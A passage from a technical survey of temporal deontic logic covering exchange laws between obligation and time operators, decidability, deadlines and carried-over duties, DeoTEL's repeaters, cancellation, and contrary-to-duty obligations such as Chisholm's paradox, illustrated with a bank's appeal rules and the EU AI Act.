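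**No-forgetting holds exactly when Rₜ₊₁ is contained in Rₜ for every t.** Suppose the containment holds and OXp is true at (t, w). Then p is true at t + 1 on every run in Rₜ(w), and therefore on every run in Rₜ₊₁(w), so XOp is true at (t, w). Conversely, suppose some run v is in Rₜ₊₁(w) but not in Rₜ(w). Let p be false at t + 1 on v and true at t + 1 on every other run. Then OXp is true at (t, w), because v is not in Rₜ(w), but XOp is false there, because v is in Rₜ₊₁(w) and p is false on it at t + 1.

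**No-learning holds exactly when Rₜ is contained in Rₜ₊₁ for every t.** Suppose the containment holds and XOp is true at (t, w). Then p is true at t + 1 on every run in Rₜ₊₁(w), which includes every run in Rₜ(w), so OXp is true at (t, w). If some run v is in Rₜ(w) but not in Rₜ₊₁(w), let p be false on v and true on all other runs at t + 1. Then XOp is true at (t, w) and OXp is false.

The containments extend from one step to any number of steps, so each law also has some consequences for □ and ◇. Under no-forgetting, every run that is ideal at a later moment is ideal now, so O□p implies □Op, and ◇Pp implies P◇p. This rules out the repealed norm in the table. It also rules out the permission that nobody has granted yet, because granting a new permission amounts to repealing a prohibition.

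Under no-learning, every run that is ideal now remains ideal later, so □Op implies O□p, ◇Op implies O◇p, and P◇p implies ◇Pp. A logic with this law cannot represent a duty that is renewed daily without being owed as a whole, a duty imposed later, or a permission withdrawn before use. Even under both laws, O◇p does not imply ◇Op, because the countermodel in the table has the same ideal runs at every moment.

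### When norms cannot change

If both laws hold, Rₜ and Rₜ₊₁ contain each other, so R is the same at every moment and the model is a product. Nobody can then add or repeal a norm while the system runs. Brunel and colleagues point out that two descriptions of legal change are contradictory in their logic: O□p ∧ X¬Op, a permanent duty that is withdrawn at the next moment, and O□p ∧ XO¬p, a permanent duty that is replaced by its opposite at the next moment. The first is contradictory because O□p makes p true at the next moment on every ideal run, and the ideal runs do not change. The contradiction in the second also depends on seriality.

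They defend this with the sentence "I have the permission to check in tomorrow", which can mean that nobody will withdraw the permission before tomorrow, or can leave that possibility open. In their logic PXp and XPp are equivalent, so only the first reading is available. They hold that if the permission will not exist tomorrow, one cannot truly claim today to have permission to check in tomorrow. This reading is reasonable for a fixed policy, but it does not help a bank whose regulator may revise the rules next year.

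A product can still represent duties that vary by date. Suppose the ideal runs of a bank's system avoid protected attributes at moments 0 to 4, and some of them use one at moment 5. Then O¬*use* is true at moments 0 to 4 and false at moment 5. R does not have to change, because the norm had an expiry date from the start. Both exchange laws, applied five times, let us write the permission at moment 5 as either XXXXXP*use* or PXXXXX*use*. Only changes that the original norms did not provide for cause a problem.

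Dates also explain why O can be exchanged with a string of X's but not with ◇. A string of X's fixes the moment, and O concerns what is true on the ideal runs at that moment. With ◇, the order matters because O◇*answer* allows the answer to come at a different moment on each ideal run, while ◇O*answer* requires a single moment at which the answer comes on all of them.

### Giving up one law or neither

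Some logics between a free combination and a product give up only one of the laws. Broersen and Brunel (2007), in *Preservation of obligations in a temporal and deontic framework*, start from a product and then count as ideal only those runs that share the actual run's past. Fewer runs share a longer past, so as long as some ideal run still matches what has happened, Rₜ₊₁ is contained in Rₜ and duties about the future survive. No-learning fails, and Soldà and colleagues explain that Broersen and Brunel gave it up because a product does not carry unfulfilled duties over to the next moment.

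A failure to act can create a new obligation without any change in the rules. Suppose the bank must answer an appeal at moment 0 or moment 1, so that the two ideal runs are the ones in the table. If the bank does nothing at moment 0, the run with an answer at moment 0 no longer shares the past of the actual run and is excluded. Only the run with an answer at moment 1 remains, so answering is obligatory at moment 1. XO*answer* is therefore true at moment 0, but OX*answer* is false there, because in one ideal run the bank answers at moment 0 and not at moment 1.

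Breaking a duty about the present moment is harder to handle, because no ideal run then matches what has happened, but seriality still requires at least one. Broersen and Brunel therefore switch to a lower level of ideality. If the runs at that level did not count as ideal before, Rₜ₊₁ is not contained in Rₜ at that step, and a duty about tomorrow that was in force before the breach may lapse.

Giordano, Martelli and Theseider Dupré (2013), in *Temporal deontic action logic for the verification of compliance to norms*, had business processes in mind and allowed formulas with X and U inside O. According to Soldà and colleagues, they gave up no-forgetting instead, so that obligations could be cancelled. If OXp → XOp were a law, a duty today to answer an appeal tomorrow would still hold tomorrow, even if the regulator abolished appeals overnight. A drafter who foresees a ground for cancellation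 can write it into the duty, as in OX(*answer* ∨ *withdrawn*), where *withdrawn* means that the applicant has withdrawn the appeal. But a logic that allows unforeseen cancellations has to reject OXp → XOp.

DeoTEL, the logic of Soldà and colleagues in which states contain obligations as facts, satisfies both laws, yet duties in it can begin and end. The two proofs above do not rule this out, because they rely on a relation Rₜ that DeoTEL lacks. In DeoTEL, OXp and XOp are each true in a state exactly when the next state contains Op. The two formulas therefore mean the same thing, so the laws hold without limiting which obligations the next state contains.

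The drawback is that a duty about the future cannot be separated from the duties that will be in force then. In DeoTEL, O passes through U as well, and ◇p abbreviates "⊤ U p", where ⊤ is always true, so O◇*answer* is equivalent to ◇O*answer*. Putting O in front of ◇ therefore cannot express a duty to answer on some day without singling one out, and Soldà and colleagues use a separate device for duties with deadlines. O also distributes over "or", so O(p ∨ q) is equivalent to Op ∨ Oq. They accept that this is somewhat strong but value it because it makes Ross's paradox harmless. "Send the letter or burn it is obligatory" becomes "sending is obligatory or burning is obligatory", which is unobjectionable if sending is obligatory.

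The choice between these logics depends on whether anyone can change the duties while the system runs. If the policy is fixed in advance, a product is adequate and gives an auditor the most exchange laws to reason with. If a legislature or regulator can intervene, the auditor needs a logic that does not assume no-forgetting, at least for the norms that can be repealed. A free combination is safe in that it assumes nothing about such changes, but the specification must then include any persistence the auditor relies on.

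### Deciding whether a set of rules is consistent

The exchange laws also affect how hard it is for a program to check whether a set of rules is consistent, meaning that some model makes all of them true. A logic is decidable if a program can always answer this question correctly in finite time.

For a free combination of linear temporal logic and standard deontic logic, the program can treat the two logics almost separately. It replaces each formula Oψ with a new atomic statement and looks for a single run that satisfies the result. It may use a combination of these new statements at a given moment only if some ideal run satisfies everything obligatory at that moment and, for each ψ that is not obligatory, some ideal run makes ψ false while satisfying everything obligatory. Looking for each ideal run is again a question about a single run, with fewer nested O's, so the procedure ends. Ideal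 runs found for one moment cannot interfere with duties at an earlier one, because Rₜ can admit runs at t that were not ideal before.

In a product they can interfere. Suppose the bank may decide a case again at any moment but has a duty to do so at most once:

□P*redo* ∧ O□(*redo* → X□¬*redo*)

In a product, every ideal run contains *redo* at most once, so each can make *redo* permitted at no more than one moment. The formula is therefore satisfiable, but only with infinitely many ideal runs, one for each moment. Brunel and colleagues use a formula of this form to show that their logic lacks the finite model property, meaning that some satisfiable formulas have only infinite models. They leave the question of whether the logic is decidable to future work.

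In a free combination, two runs are enough to satisfy both rules. Let *redo* be true only at moment 0 on the first run and at every moment on the second. Let the first be the only ideal run at moment 0, and the second the only ideal run from moment 1 on. The permission to decide again then holds at every moment, but the duty to do so at most once holds only at moment 0. A consistency check in a free combination would therefore approve the pair of rules because the duty can lapse, which the drafter probably did not intend.

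A product can be decidable even if it needs infinitely many runs. When no O stands inside another, a program can record only which combinations of subformulas occur on the ideal runs at each moment, without tracking the individual runs. With n subformulas there are at most 2ⁿ combinations, and a record is a set of these, so the number of possible records is finite. The program searches for an infinite sequence of records that fit together, and checks that the events required by ◇ or U do occur. With ten subformulas there are up to 1,024 combinations, and the number of possible records has 309 digits. The program does not have to store them all at once, but even one record may take exponentially many bits. The method extends to nested O's, but each level of nesting adds a further exponential.

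For the logic of knowledge, it is known precisely how much harder the exchange laws make the problem. Joseph Halpern and Moshe Vardi showed in 1989 that, for one agent reasoning in linear time, the problem without exchange laws is PSPACE-complete, so a program can solve it with memory polynomial in the length of the formula. With both laws it is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially. For other pairs of logics, the laws can make the problem undecidable. S4, the modal logic of reflexive and transitive relations, is decidable, and so is the free combination of two copies of it. However, David Gabelaia, Agi Kurucz, Frank Wolter and Michael Zakharyaschev proved in 2005 that the product of two copies is undecidable. Their proof relies on both relations being transitive, which standard deontic logic does not require of R.

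Fewer results exist for logics between the extremes. *Decision Procedures for a Deontic Logic Modeling Temporal Inheritance of Obligations* addresses the problem for logics in which unmet duties pass to later moments, with security policy verification as the application.

DeoTEL is also EXPSPACE-complete, but its complexity comes from default reasoning, which lets a program draw conclusions from the absence of evidence, and not from the exchange laws. Because O passes through the temporal operators and through "or", a program can push every O inwards until it stands directly in front of an atomic statement, then replace each such pair with a new atom. Soldà and colleagues use this to translate DeoTEL, with only a polynomial increase in length, into a temporal logic that has default reasoning and the same complexity but no O. For a restricted class of rules, which still covers all the examples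 in their paper, the problem is PSPACE-complete and can be translated into ordinary linear temporal logic. In a product, a program cannot push O inwards through "or" in this way. If there are two ideal runs, one with only p and the other with only q, then O(p ∨ q) is true but neither Op nor Oq is, so the program has to keep track of what happens on different ideal runs.

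## Duties that last: deadlines, carrying over, discharge and cancellation

The exchange laws move a duty about one fixed moment forward or backward in time, but many duties in a specification have no fixed moment. They begin with an event, such as the arrival of an appeal, and last until someone does what they require, a deadline passes, or someone with authority withdraws them.

### Three kinds of duty

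Soldà and colleagues sort duties by how long they last. Punctual obligations require their content to hold when they arise, while achievement obligations require it to hold at least once before a deadline. Maintenance obligations also have a deadline. Suppose the bank must log each appeal on arrival (*log*), avoid protected attributes while a file is open, and answer each appeal before the file closes.

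| | Punctual: log the appeal | Maintenance: avoid protected attributes | Achievement: answer the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts | when the appeal arrives | when the file opens | when the appeal arrives |
| What fulfils it | *log* at that moment | ¬*use*, separately at each moment | the first *answer*, up to the deadline |
| What violates it | no *log* at that moment | every *use* while the duty lasts | the deadline, if no answer has come |
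| Ends | at once | when the file closes | at the answer or the deadline, whichever comes first |

The bank can violate the maintenance duty many times in one file. If its system uses a protected attribute on three days, that makes three violations. It can violate the achievement duty only once per appeal, at the deadline. Until then, an unanswered appeal neither fulfils nor violates the duty, so a specification needs a way to show that a duty is pending.

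Drafters may disagree about whether a duty continues after its deadline. In the table, an achievement duty of this kind ends at its deadline, whereas a tenant who misses the date for the rent normally still owes it. If the bank should still owe an answer after the deadline, the drafter has to add another duty that arises from the violation.

### When the deadline never arrives

"Until" is the obvious operator for a duty with a deadline, but its strong version (U) and weak version (W) differ if the deadline never comes. The strong version is too demanding for the maintenance duty, because ¬*use* U *closed* is true only if the file eventually closes. If the file stays open forever, the bank violates this formula even if its system never uses a protected attribute. Under ¬*use* W *closed*, the bank only has to avoid using a protected attribute while the file is open.

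The appeal rule needs the strong version of "until", because the weak one lets the bank ignore an appeal if the file never closes. A drafter who uses one version throughout the specification will therefore get one of the two rules wrong, unless every file is certain to close.

In these formulas "until" is part of the content of the duty. It can also stand outside O and describe how long the duty lasts. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) gives the example of a borrower who must pay interest every year until she repays a loan that has no fixed repayment date. Written as (O*interest*) U *repaid*, the rule implies that she will repay. If she never does, the formula is false, even though her duty to pay interest never lapsed. In that case (O*interest*) W *repaid* is true, and the duty continues forever.

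### Carrying an unmet duty forward

If the bank must answer an appeal now or later and does not answer now, it should still have to answer at the next moment. The general principle, called propagation, is

O◇p ∧ ¬p → XO◇p

It fails in a plain product, where the same runs are ideal at every moment. One example has two ideal runs and an actual run on which the bank never answers.

| Run | Moment 0 | Moment 1 | From moment 2 on |
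|---|---|---|---|
| v₀ (ideal) | answer | no answer | no answer |
| v₁ (ideal) | no answer | answer | no answer |
| w (actual) | no answer | no answer | no answer |

At moment 0 of w, O◇*answer* is true because both ideal runs contain an answer. The bank does not answer, but the duty still disappears at moment 1, where O◇*answer* is false because v₀ has no answer from that moment on.

The bank had no duty to answer immediately at either moment, since v₁ has no answer at moment 0 and v₀ has none at moment 1, so it broke no such duty. The conjunction O◇*answer* ∧ ¬◇*answer* is true at moment 0, but only someone who already knows the rest of the run can tell, and by moment 1 there is no duty left for an auditor to cite.

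Both exchange laws hold in this model but propagation fails, so the laws do not imply propagation. It fails because of v₀, a run on which the bank answered on time and owes nothing more. In the product, what the real bank owes still depends on that run.

### Keeping only the runs that match the past

Broersen and Brunel require ideal runs to share the actual run's past, which rules out runs like v₀. Let Rₜ(w) be the set of originally ideal runs that have the same states as w at every moment before t. Under this requirement, propagation holds for an atomic statement p as long as Rₜ(w) is not empty.

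Suppose O◇p is true and p is false at moment t of w, and let v be any run in Rₜ₊₁(w). Then v is also in Rₜ(w), so p is true on v at t or later. But v agrees with w at t, where p is false, so p is true on v at some moment after t. Hence ◇p is true at moment t + 1 of v. Since this holds for every v in Rₜ₊₁(w), XO◇p is true at moment t of w.

This gives up no-learning, because at moment 1 only v₁ still matches what has happened, and answering becomes obligatory then. The bank again fails to answer, and at moment 2 neither ideal run matches what has happened.

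The set Rₜ(w) of ideal runs contains no run that agrees with w at t if and only if w violates a duty about its state at t. Suppose there are finitely many atomic statements, and let s be the conjunction that completely describes the state of w at t. If every run in Rₜ(w) differs from w at t, then O¬s and s are both true, which is a violation. Conversely, if w violates a duty about its present state, every run in Rₜ(w) satisfies that duty and so differs from w at t. Broersen and Brunel likewise describe the states where duties propagate as those without a violation of this kind.

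After such a violation, either the set of ideal runs is empty and Op → Pp fails, or runs that were not ideal before are admitted and no-forgetting fails. Broersen and Brunel give up no-forgetting when they switch to a lower level of ideality. The effect on the bank's other duties depends on which runs are at that level. Suppose the system never uses a protected attribute on v₁. If it uses one at moment 2 on some of the newly admitted runs, the ban on protected attributes lapses because the bank failed to answer a letter. A drafter would presumably want the new runs to differ from the old ones only in the missing answer, but the requirement to share the past does not guarantee this. The problem also matters for computer security, where a policy may impose duties that users have not yet met. *Decision Procedures for a Deontic Logic Modeling Temporal Inheritance of Obligations*, by Balbiani,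 Broersen and Brunel, calls the carrying over of unmet duties "temporal inheritance".

### Why an achievement needs a deadline

Propagation alone lets the bank postpone an open-ended duty for ever without breaking it. Suppose that for every moment n there is an ideal run in which the bank answers only at n. If the bank never answers, then at any moment t the ideal runs with an answer at t or later still match its past. O◇*answer* therefore stays true for ever, but O*answer* is never true, because in some of these runs the answer comes after t.

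If the ideal runs include only those with an answer at moment 5 or earlier, a bank that reaches moment 5 without having answered has only one ideal run left, in which it answers at that moment. O*answer* is then true, so the achievement duty has become a punctual one at the last possible moment.

Broersen (2006), in *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL*, argues that achievement obligations in general need a deadline, because without one nobody could violate them. Someone with a duty to stop smoking some day can always say that the day is still to come. Broersen holds that most deontic logicians would refuse to call such a duty an obligation.

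The paper considers the objection that a borrower with a duty to return a library book some day does seem to violate it by burning the book. Broersen accepts the example but replies that it does not extend to a duty to stop smoking, since it is hard to see how anyone could destroy the possibility of stopping, and adds that a duty to return a book means more than a duty not to destroy it. Broersen makes an exception for requirements on designers. A designer may have to build a program that divides its effort fairly among its goals in the long run, and a design can fail that requirement even though the program never violates it at any particular moment. An ethical specification may contain requirements on both designers and programs, so a formula without a deadline is not always a mistake, but it is a poor guide for a system that has to decide what to do next.

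### Logics with deadlines built in

Research on deadlines predates that argument. *Combining dynamic deontic logic and temporal logic for the specification of deadlines* (Dignum and Kuiper, 1997) starts from a software agent with an agenda, a list of things it ought to do and when. Its logic combines temporal operators with a deontic logic of actions. A duty can start at a given time or with an event, and the agent may have to act immediately, as soon as possible, before a deadline, or periodically. "Immediately" and "before a deadline" correspond to punctual and achievement duties. "As soon as possible" is different, because the moment of violation depends on what the agent could have done. Some years later, *A State/Event Temporal Deontic Logic*, by Brunel and colleagues, introduced a separate operator for obligations with deadlines.

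In Broersen's logic, O(p ≤ d : ξ) means that certain agents must achieve p no later than d or incur the penalty ξ. For example, Dutch drivers must indicate before they turn off or risk a fine. The formula is true when the agents have no strategy guaranteeing that d occurs, that p has not occurred by then, and that ξ is false at that moment. Drivers can avoid having to indicate by not turning, so Broersen calls this a temporal order obligation. It becomes a real deadline obligation when the agents cannot prevent d, as with a calendar date.

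The penalty ξ must be capable of being either true or false. If ξ is always true, the formula is true for every p and d and does not distinguish good conduct from bad. If ξ is impossible, the agents cannot reach d without p, and the duty becomes a hard constraint on the system.

*Linking sanctions to norms in practice* reports that an earlier version, which Broersen and colleagues built on branching time, cannot represent the recurring duty to pay rent every month. Its definition requires that there is never a violation if the agent performs the required action, so a tenant who pays in January cannot be in violation for February. The paper instead labels each violation with the norm, the agent, the moment from which the conduct counted as a violation, and the moment when it occurred. Two missed payments are then two violations, and the landlord can link a separate fine or repair to each.

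The same paper lists the parts of a norm as an activation condition, a deactivation condition, a condition for fulfilment or violation, a deadline, a repair and a punishment. The deadline need not coincide with deactivation. For example, a ban on littering in a square applies from when a person enters until she leaves, but it has no deadline because dropping litter is itself the violation. A second norm can then require her to pick up the litter within a few moments, with a fine only if she fails to.

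### One deadline implies all the later ones

Ross's paradox, in which a duty to mail a letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it, has a temporal form that affects any count of violations. Soldà and colleagues give the example of a duty to pay by the end of January. This can be written as O(¬*jan* W *pay*), where *jan* is true on the last day of January. If *feb* is true on the last day of February, every run that satisfies ¬*jan* W *pay* also satisfies ¬*feb* W *pay*, because February ends after January. In standard deontic logic, the duty to pay by the end of January therefore implies a duty to pay by the end of February, and so on for every later month.

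Suppose software counts how many of these duties a tenant violates. If she pays on 10 February, she has violated one duty and fulfilled the duties for all later deadlines. If she has paid nothing by the end of December, she has violated twelve, and if each violation carries a fine, she would be fined twelve times for one unpaid bill.

The usual reply to Ross's paradox, that the original duty still holds, is fair if we only ask what is obligatory, but it does not correct the count of violations. A drafter can keep standard deontic logic and count only violations of the norms she wrote down, giving each its own violation constant. Broersen's operator does not allow this particular inference because it ties the penalty to the moment of one deadline, so a penalty at the end of January does not imply another at the end of February.

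Soldà and colleagues prevent the derivation by not applying O to formulas about deadlines. They admit that this limits which temporal obligations their logic, DeoTEL, can derive, and that some readers may see the limit as a drawback. DeoTEL needs another way to express deadlines in any case, because its O distributes over "until". O(¬*closed* U *answer*) is equivalent to (O¬*closed*) U (O*answer*), which means that closing the file is forbidden until answering is obligatory. If answering is obligatory straight away, the formula is true whatever the bank does.

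### The repeater

DeoTEL's device for lasting duties is the repeater, a new atomic statement that stands for "this rule is still running". A repeater has a formula α that it applies at each moment and a set S of stopping conditions. Two axioms govern it:

- **Derivation:** whenever the repeater is true, α is true.
- **Carrying over:** if the repeater is true now, no condition in S is true now, and nothing shows that someone has cancelled it at the next moment, then it is true at the next moment.

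The second axiom is where DeoTEL's default reasoning comes in.

For a maintenance duty to keep *p* true until *d*, α is O*p* and S contains only *d*. The repeater produces a new punctual duty at each moment, up to and including the moment when *d* becomes true. For an achievement duty to make *p* true by *d*, α is the conditional (*d* ∨ *p*) → O*p* and S contains both *d* and *p*. While neither is true, the repeater continues but no punctual duty arises. If *p* becomes true first, O*p* becomes true at the same moment, which counts as one fulfilment. If *d* becomes true first, O*p* becomes true without *p*, which counts as one violation. In both cases the repeater then stops.

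This makes the count correct, but it also means no formula of the form O*p* is true while the duty is pending, so an auditor listing the bank's outstanding duties has to look at the repeaters. In DeoTEL, a duty is also violated only if there is explicit evidence that *p* is false. If the log doesn't record whether the bank answered, the duty at the deadline is neither fulfilled nor violated.

Soldà and colleagues illustrate the three kinds of duty with quarantine rules:

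- **Rule A (maintenance):** a person who tests positive must stay in quarantine until she tests negative.
- **Rule B (achievement):** a person who tests positive while in quarantine must report her quarantine before she tests negative.
- **Rule C (punctual):** while she is violating a duty to be in quarantine, she must not report that she is in quarantine.

Consider a person who tests positive in quarantine, leaves two moments later, and never sends a report.

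| Moment | What happens | Punctual duties from rules A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | positive test, in quarantine | stay in quarantine | fulfilled |
| 1 | in quarantine | stay in quarantine | fulfilled |
| 2 | outside quarantine | stay in quarantine | violated |
| 3 | negative test, outside quarantine | stay in quarantine; report | both violated |

Both repeaters start at moment 0 and stop after moment 3. The maintenance duty stays in force after its first violation, so the person violates it again at moment 3. Rule B produces nothing until the negative test arrives. Rule C forbids a report at moments 2 and 3, so at moment 3 reporting is both obligatory and forbidden. DeoTEL allows this conflict because the person has certainly broken one of the two duties.

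Repeaters also work for permissions. A permission to stay somewhere until a deadline produces a punctual permission at each moment. If a person can use a right only once, such as the right to return a product, then using it is also one of the stopping conditions.

Each repeater is a single statement, however, so starting it again while it is running has no effect. If an applicant sends two appeals before the bank answers and both start the same repeater, one answer discharges both duties. To keep the duties separate, the drafter has to give each appeal its own repeater. Monthly rent doesn't cause this problem if each duty ends before the next begins, because the trigger can then restart the repeater.

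### Cancellation and suspension

In DeoTEL, a rule cancels a duty by asserting the explicit negation of its repeater. In Soldà and colleagues' example, the end of a lockdown cancels both the duty to stay in quarantine and the duty to report it. If the lockdown ends before the negative test, the second axiom no longer carries the repeaters forward. From then on, the person neither fulfils nor violates these duties, though any earlier violation remains in the states where it happened.

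The quarantine rules still have two problems. If someone tests positive at the moment the lockdown ends, rule A makes the quarantine repeater true and the cancellation rule makes its negation true. No model of DeoTEL contains both, so the rules become inconsistent with an ordinary sequence of events. Someone who tests positive a week later still has to quarantine, because rule A applies whether or not there is a lockdown. Adding "during a lockdown" to the trigger of rule A solves both problems.

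Suspension is milder than cancellation. Soldà and colleagues give an exception that permits a person to leave quarantine from the start of an emergency until somebody has dealt with it. They weaken rule A so that it makes quarantine obligatory only if no permission to leave exists. During the emergency, the repeater keeps running but produces no duty. Once the permission ends, the duty returns without a new positive test.

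A drafter who has only linear temporal logic can build a simple repeater by hand. For DeoTEL's restricted class of rules, the translation into that logic makes a statement true exactly when some rule supports it, and she can do the same for the appeal rule. Let *due* mean that an answer is due, and *cancel* that someone cancels the duty. At moment 0, *due* has the same truth value as *appeal*, and afterwards:

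□(X*due* ↔ (X*appeal* ∨ (*due* ∧ ¬*answer* ∧ ¬*closed* ∧ ¬X*cancel*)))

An answer is due at the next moment if an appeal arrives then. It is also due then if it is due now and no answer, file closure or cancellation intervenes. The bank violates the rule when *due* ∧ *closed* ∧ ¬*answer* is true. If an appeal and a cancellation coincide, the appeal takes precedence, so no contradiction arises.

### Duties that actions create

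The formula for *due* lists what starts a duty and what ends it, and otherwise leaves the duty unchanged. Formulas of this form are called successor state axioms. Raymond Reiter used them in the situation calculus, a language for reasoning about action in which a situation is the sequence of actions performed so far. They address the frame problem, which is how to state what an action leaves unchanged without listing every unaffected fact. The problem arises for duties too, since paying a fine should end the obligation to pay it without affecting the person's contracts.

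In *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026) extend Reiter's solution to cover duties, and they intend it for legal contracts. They distinguish actions that create a duty, actions that release the agent from one, and actions that do neither. In their example, an agent walks to a locked door at time 20, which changes none of its duties. At time 30 it unlocks the door and acquires a duty to have it locked again. Locking the door at time 40 ends that duty and creates a duty to notify the manager. The agent notifies the manager at time 50, which ends the second duty.

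As in standard deontic logic, a statement is obligatory in a situation if it is true in all of the situation's ideal alternatives. When the agent performs an ordinary action, the new situation's ideal alternatives are the results of performing the same action in each of the old ones. An action that creates a duty keeps only those results in which the duty's content is true. The main theorem is that such an action creates its duty, and that the duty persists through later actions until one makes its content true, which ends the duty.

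The framework has no deadlines, and Kalala and colleagues leave violations to future work. This makes their formula for the door hard to interpret. Immediately after the agent unlocks the door, it is obligatory that the door be locked, but it is not locked, so by the usual definition the agent is already violating its duty. They explain the formula as a duty to lock the door in some later situation, but the formula contains no temporal operator to express this.

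The release of a duty is a more serious problem. When the agent notifies the manager, the construction keeps only the successors in which the manager has not been notified. There are none, because notifying the manager has its usual effect in the alternatives too. Every statement therefore becomes obligatory, including the one that was supposed to stop being obligatory. The proof that the duty ends depends on the assumption that at least one alternative remains. Even if one did, it would now be obligatory that the manager not be notified.

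To end a duty without imposing its opposite, the new ideal alternatives would have to include some in which the duty's content is true and some in which it is false. Recording the pending duty as a fact of the situation, as *due* does, is simpler. The successor state axiom for *due* can then make it false when the agent notifies the manager, without changing the ideal alternatives.

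## Duties that arise after a violation

The repair rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation because the bank has to decide a case again only if its system has already used a protected attribute. The European Union's AI Act contains similar rules. Under Article 20(1), providers who have reason to think that a high-risk system does not conform to the Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (Lawniczak, 2025) classes this as a contrary-to-duty obligation because the Act requires high-risk systems to comply in the first place. The new duty may fall on someone other than the offender. Under Article 36(4), if a body that assesses AI systems fails in its obligations, the authority that designated it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation.

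A specification without usable duties of this kind gives an automated system no instructions for limiting the damage after its first breach. Part of Priya and Rao's specification has this gap. One axiom forbids unethical actions only if the system is ethical, and another classifies every biased system as unethical, so the prohibition stops applying once bias appears. Priya and Rao also assume that a system which keeps learning will eventually be free of bias, but this prediction doesn't require the system to repair anything. Kalala and colleagues plan to close a similar gap in their logic of actions by adding explicit statements of violation, which would trigger secondary duties.

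Adding the missing duties can be worse than omitting them if it makes the specification inconsistent after a breach. Every statement then follows from the specification, including that the system must stop and that it must carry on.

### Chisholm's four sentences

The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the standard example of this problem in 1963. Pigozzi and van der Torre give a version that runs roughly as follows:

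1. A certain man ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The four sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Their wording suggests the formulas O*go*, O(*go* → *tell*), ¬*go* → O¬*tell* and ¬*go*. In standard deontic logic, the first two imply O*tell* by deontic detachment, and the other two imply O¬*tell* by factual detachment. The man therefore ought to tell his neighbours and ought not to tell them, which contradicts axiom D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* traces the paradox to these two inferences.

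A drafter can avoid the contradiction by moving O in sentence 2 or 3, but then one of the sentences becomes redundant.

| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(*go* → *tell*) | ¬*go* → O¬*tell* | contradiction |
| O(*go* → *tell*) | O(¬*go* → ¬*tell*) | 3 follows from 1 |
| *go* → O*tell* | ¬*go* → O¬*tell* | 2 follows from 4 |
| *go* → O*tell* | O(¬*go* → ¬*tell*) | 3 follows from 1, and 2 from 4 |

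The redundancy matters because it leaves the man with no guidance about what to do if he stays at home. If he goes in every ideal world, O(¬*go* → ¬*tell*) is true only because its condition is false in all of them, and O(¬*go* → *tell*) is true for the same reason.

Giving up axiom D does not help either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* points out that, even without D, a single conflict of the form O*p* ∧ O¬*p* makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. No world satisfies both *p* and ¬*p*, so no world can be ideal, which seriality would rule out.

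The bank's rules avoid the contradiction because they do not forbid a second decision when the first used no protected attribute. Without temporal operators, the rules are O¬*use* and *use* → O*redo*. If the system uses a protected attribute, they imply O(¬*use* ∧ *redo*), so in every ideal world the bank decides a case again although nothing was wrong with the first decision. This is known as the pragmatic oddity. In the Internet Encyclopedia's example, someone ought to keep a promise and also apologise for not keeping it.

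The AI Act raises the same issue. Lawniczak first reads it as saying that a provider must not take corrective action on a system that complies, which completes Chisholm's pattern, but notes that "need not" may be a better reading. The weaker reading avoids the contradiction, but the result is still odd because it would be obligatory both that the system complies and that the provider corrects it.

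### A separate moment for each duty

The promise example is easier to handle if each duty has its own date. On Monday a woman promises to help a friend on Friday. If she breaks the promise, she ought to apologise on Saturday, and if she keeps it, she ought not to. On Monday she therefore has a duty to help on Friday and a duty not to apologise on Saturday. Once she has broken the promise, she instead has a duty to apologise on Saturday. The two duties about the apology contradict each other, but they are not in force at the same time.

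Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, describe the models behind this solution, including one that Job van Eck published in 1982. In these branching-time models, only courses of events that share the actual past are still possible, and the ideal ones must be among them, as in Broersen and Brunel's logic. On Saturday the broken promise is settled, so a duty to keep it can no longer be in force, although it is still true that the duty was violated on Friday.

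For the loan system, suppose that a first decision is due at moment 1 and that any second decision comes at moment 2. The rules are:

- □O¬*use*
- □(*use* → XO*redo*)

If the system uses a protected attribute at moment 1, O¬*use* ∧ *use* is true at that moment and marks the violation. At moment 2 the bank can no longer change how it made the first decision, and O*redo* is true. The general ban continues, so O(*redo* ∧ ¬*use*) is true as well. This conjunction was odd when both parts concerned the same decision, but here it correctly requires the bank to decide again without using the attribute.

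The order of the operators in XO matters, because if the rule were *use* → OX*redo*, O(¬*use* ∧ X*redo*) would be true at moment 1 and the pragmatic oddity would return. The oddity also returns in any logic with the no-learning law, because XO*redo* then implies OX*redo*.

No-forgetting leads to a contradiction if the bank also has a rule against reopening clean cases, O(¬*use* → X¬*redo*). Together with O¬*use*, this rule implies OX¬*redo* at moment 1. No-forgetting turns that into XO¬*redo*, which contradicts XO*redo*. No-learning also leads to a contradiction, because it turns XO*redo* into OX*redo*, which contradicts OX¬*redo*. The temporal solution to Chisholm's full pattern therefore needs a logic in which both exchange laws can fail after a violation, which rules out a product.

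Putting dates on duties also doesn't settle whether unrelated duties survive a violation. If the bank fails to answer an appeal, for example, its ban on using protected attributes could end. Prakken and Sergot once thought temporal cases were unproblematic, but changed their minds because of a similar example, in which someone who misses a neighbour's party should still have a duty to pay her taxes later.

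Chisholm's own example is further complicated because the man has to tell his neighbours he is coming before he goes. If he has decided to stay at home but could still set out, his absence is not settled, so he still has a duty to go and, by deontic detachment, a duty to say that he is coming. He acquires the duty not to say so only when he can no longer get there, perhaps because he has missed the last train. Telling him to say he is coming after he has decided to stay at home would be bad advice, because his neighbours are relying on the message.

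José Carmo and Andrew Jones deal with such cases by treating an agent's decisions as fixed for some purposes. Their logic has "ideal" obligations, which ignore those decisions, and "actual" ones, which take them into account. The Internet Encyclopedia objects that a person cannot follow both when they conflict, and that it is unclear which should guide her. Lawniczak nevertheless encoded selected contrary-to-duty rules from the AI Act in this logic, and automated reasoning tools handled them successfully.

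### Two duties at one moment

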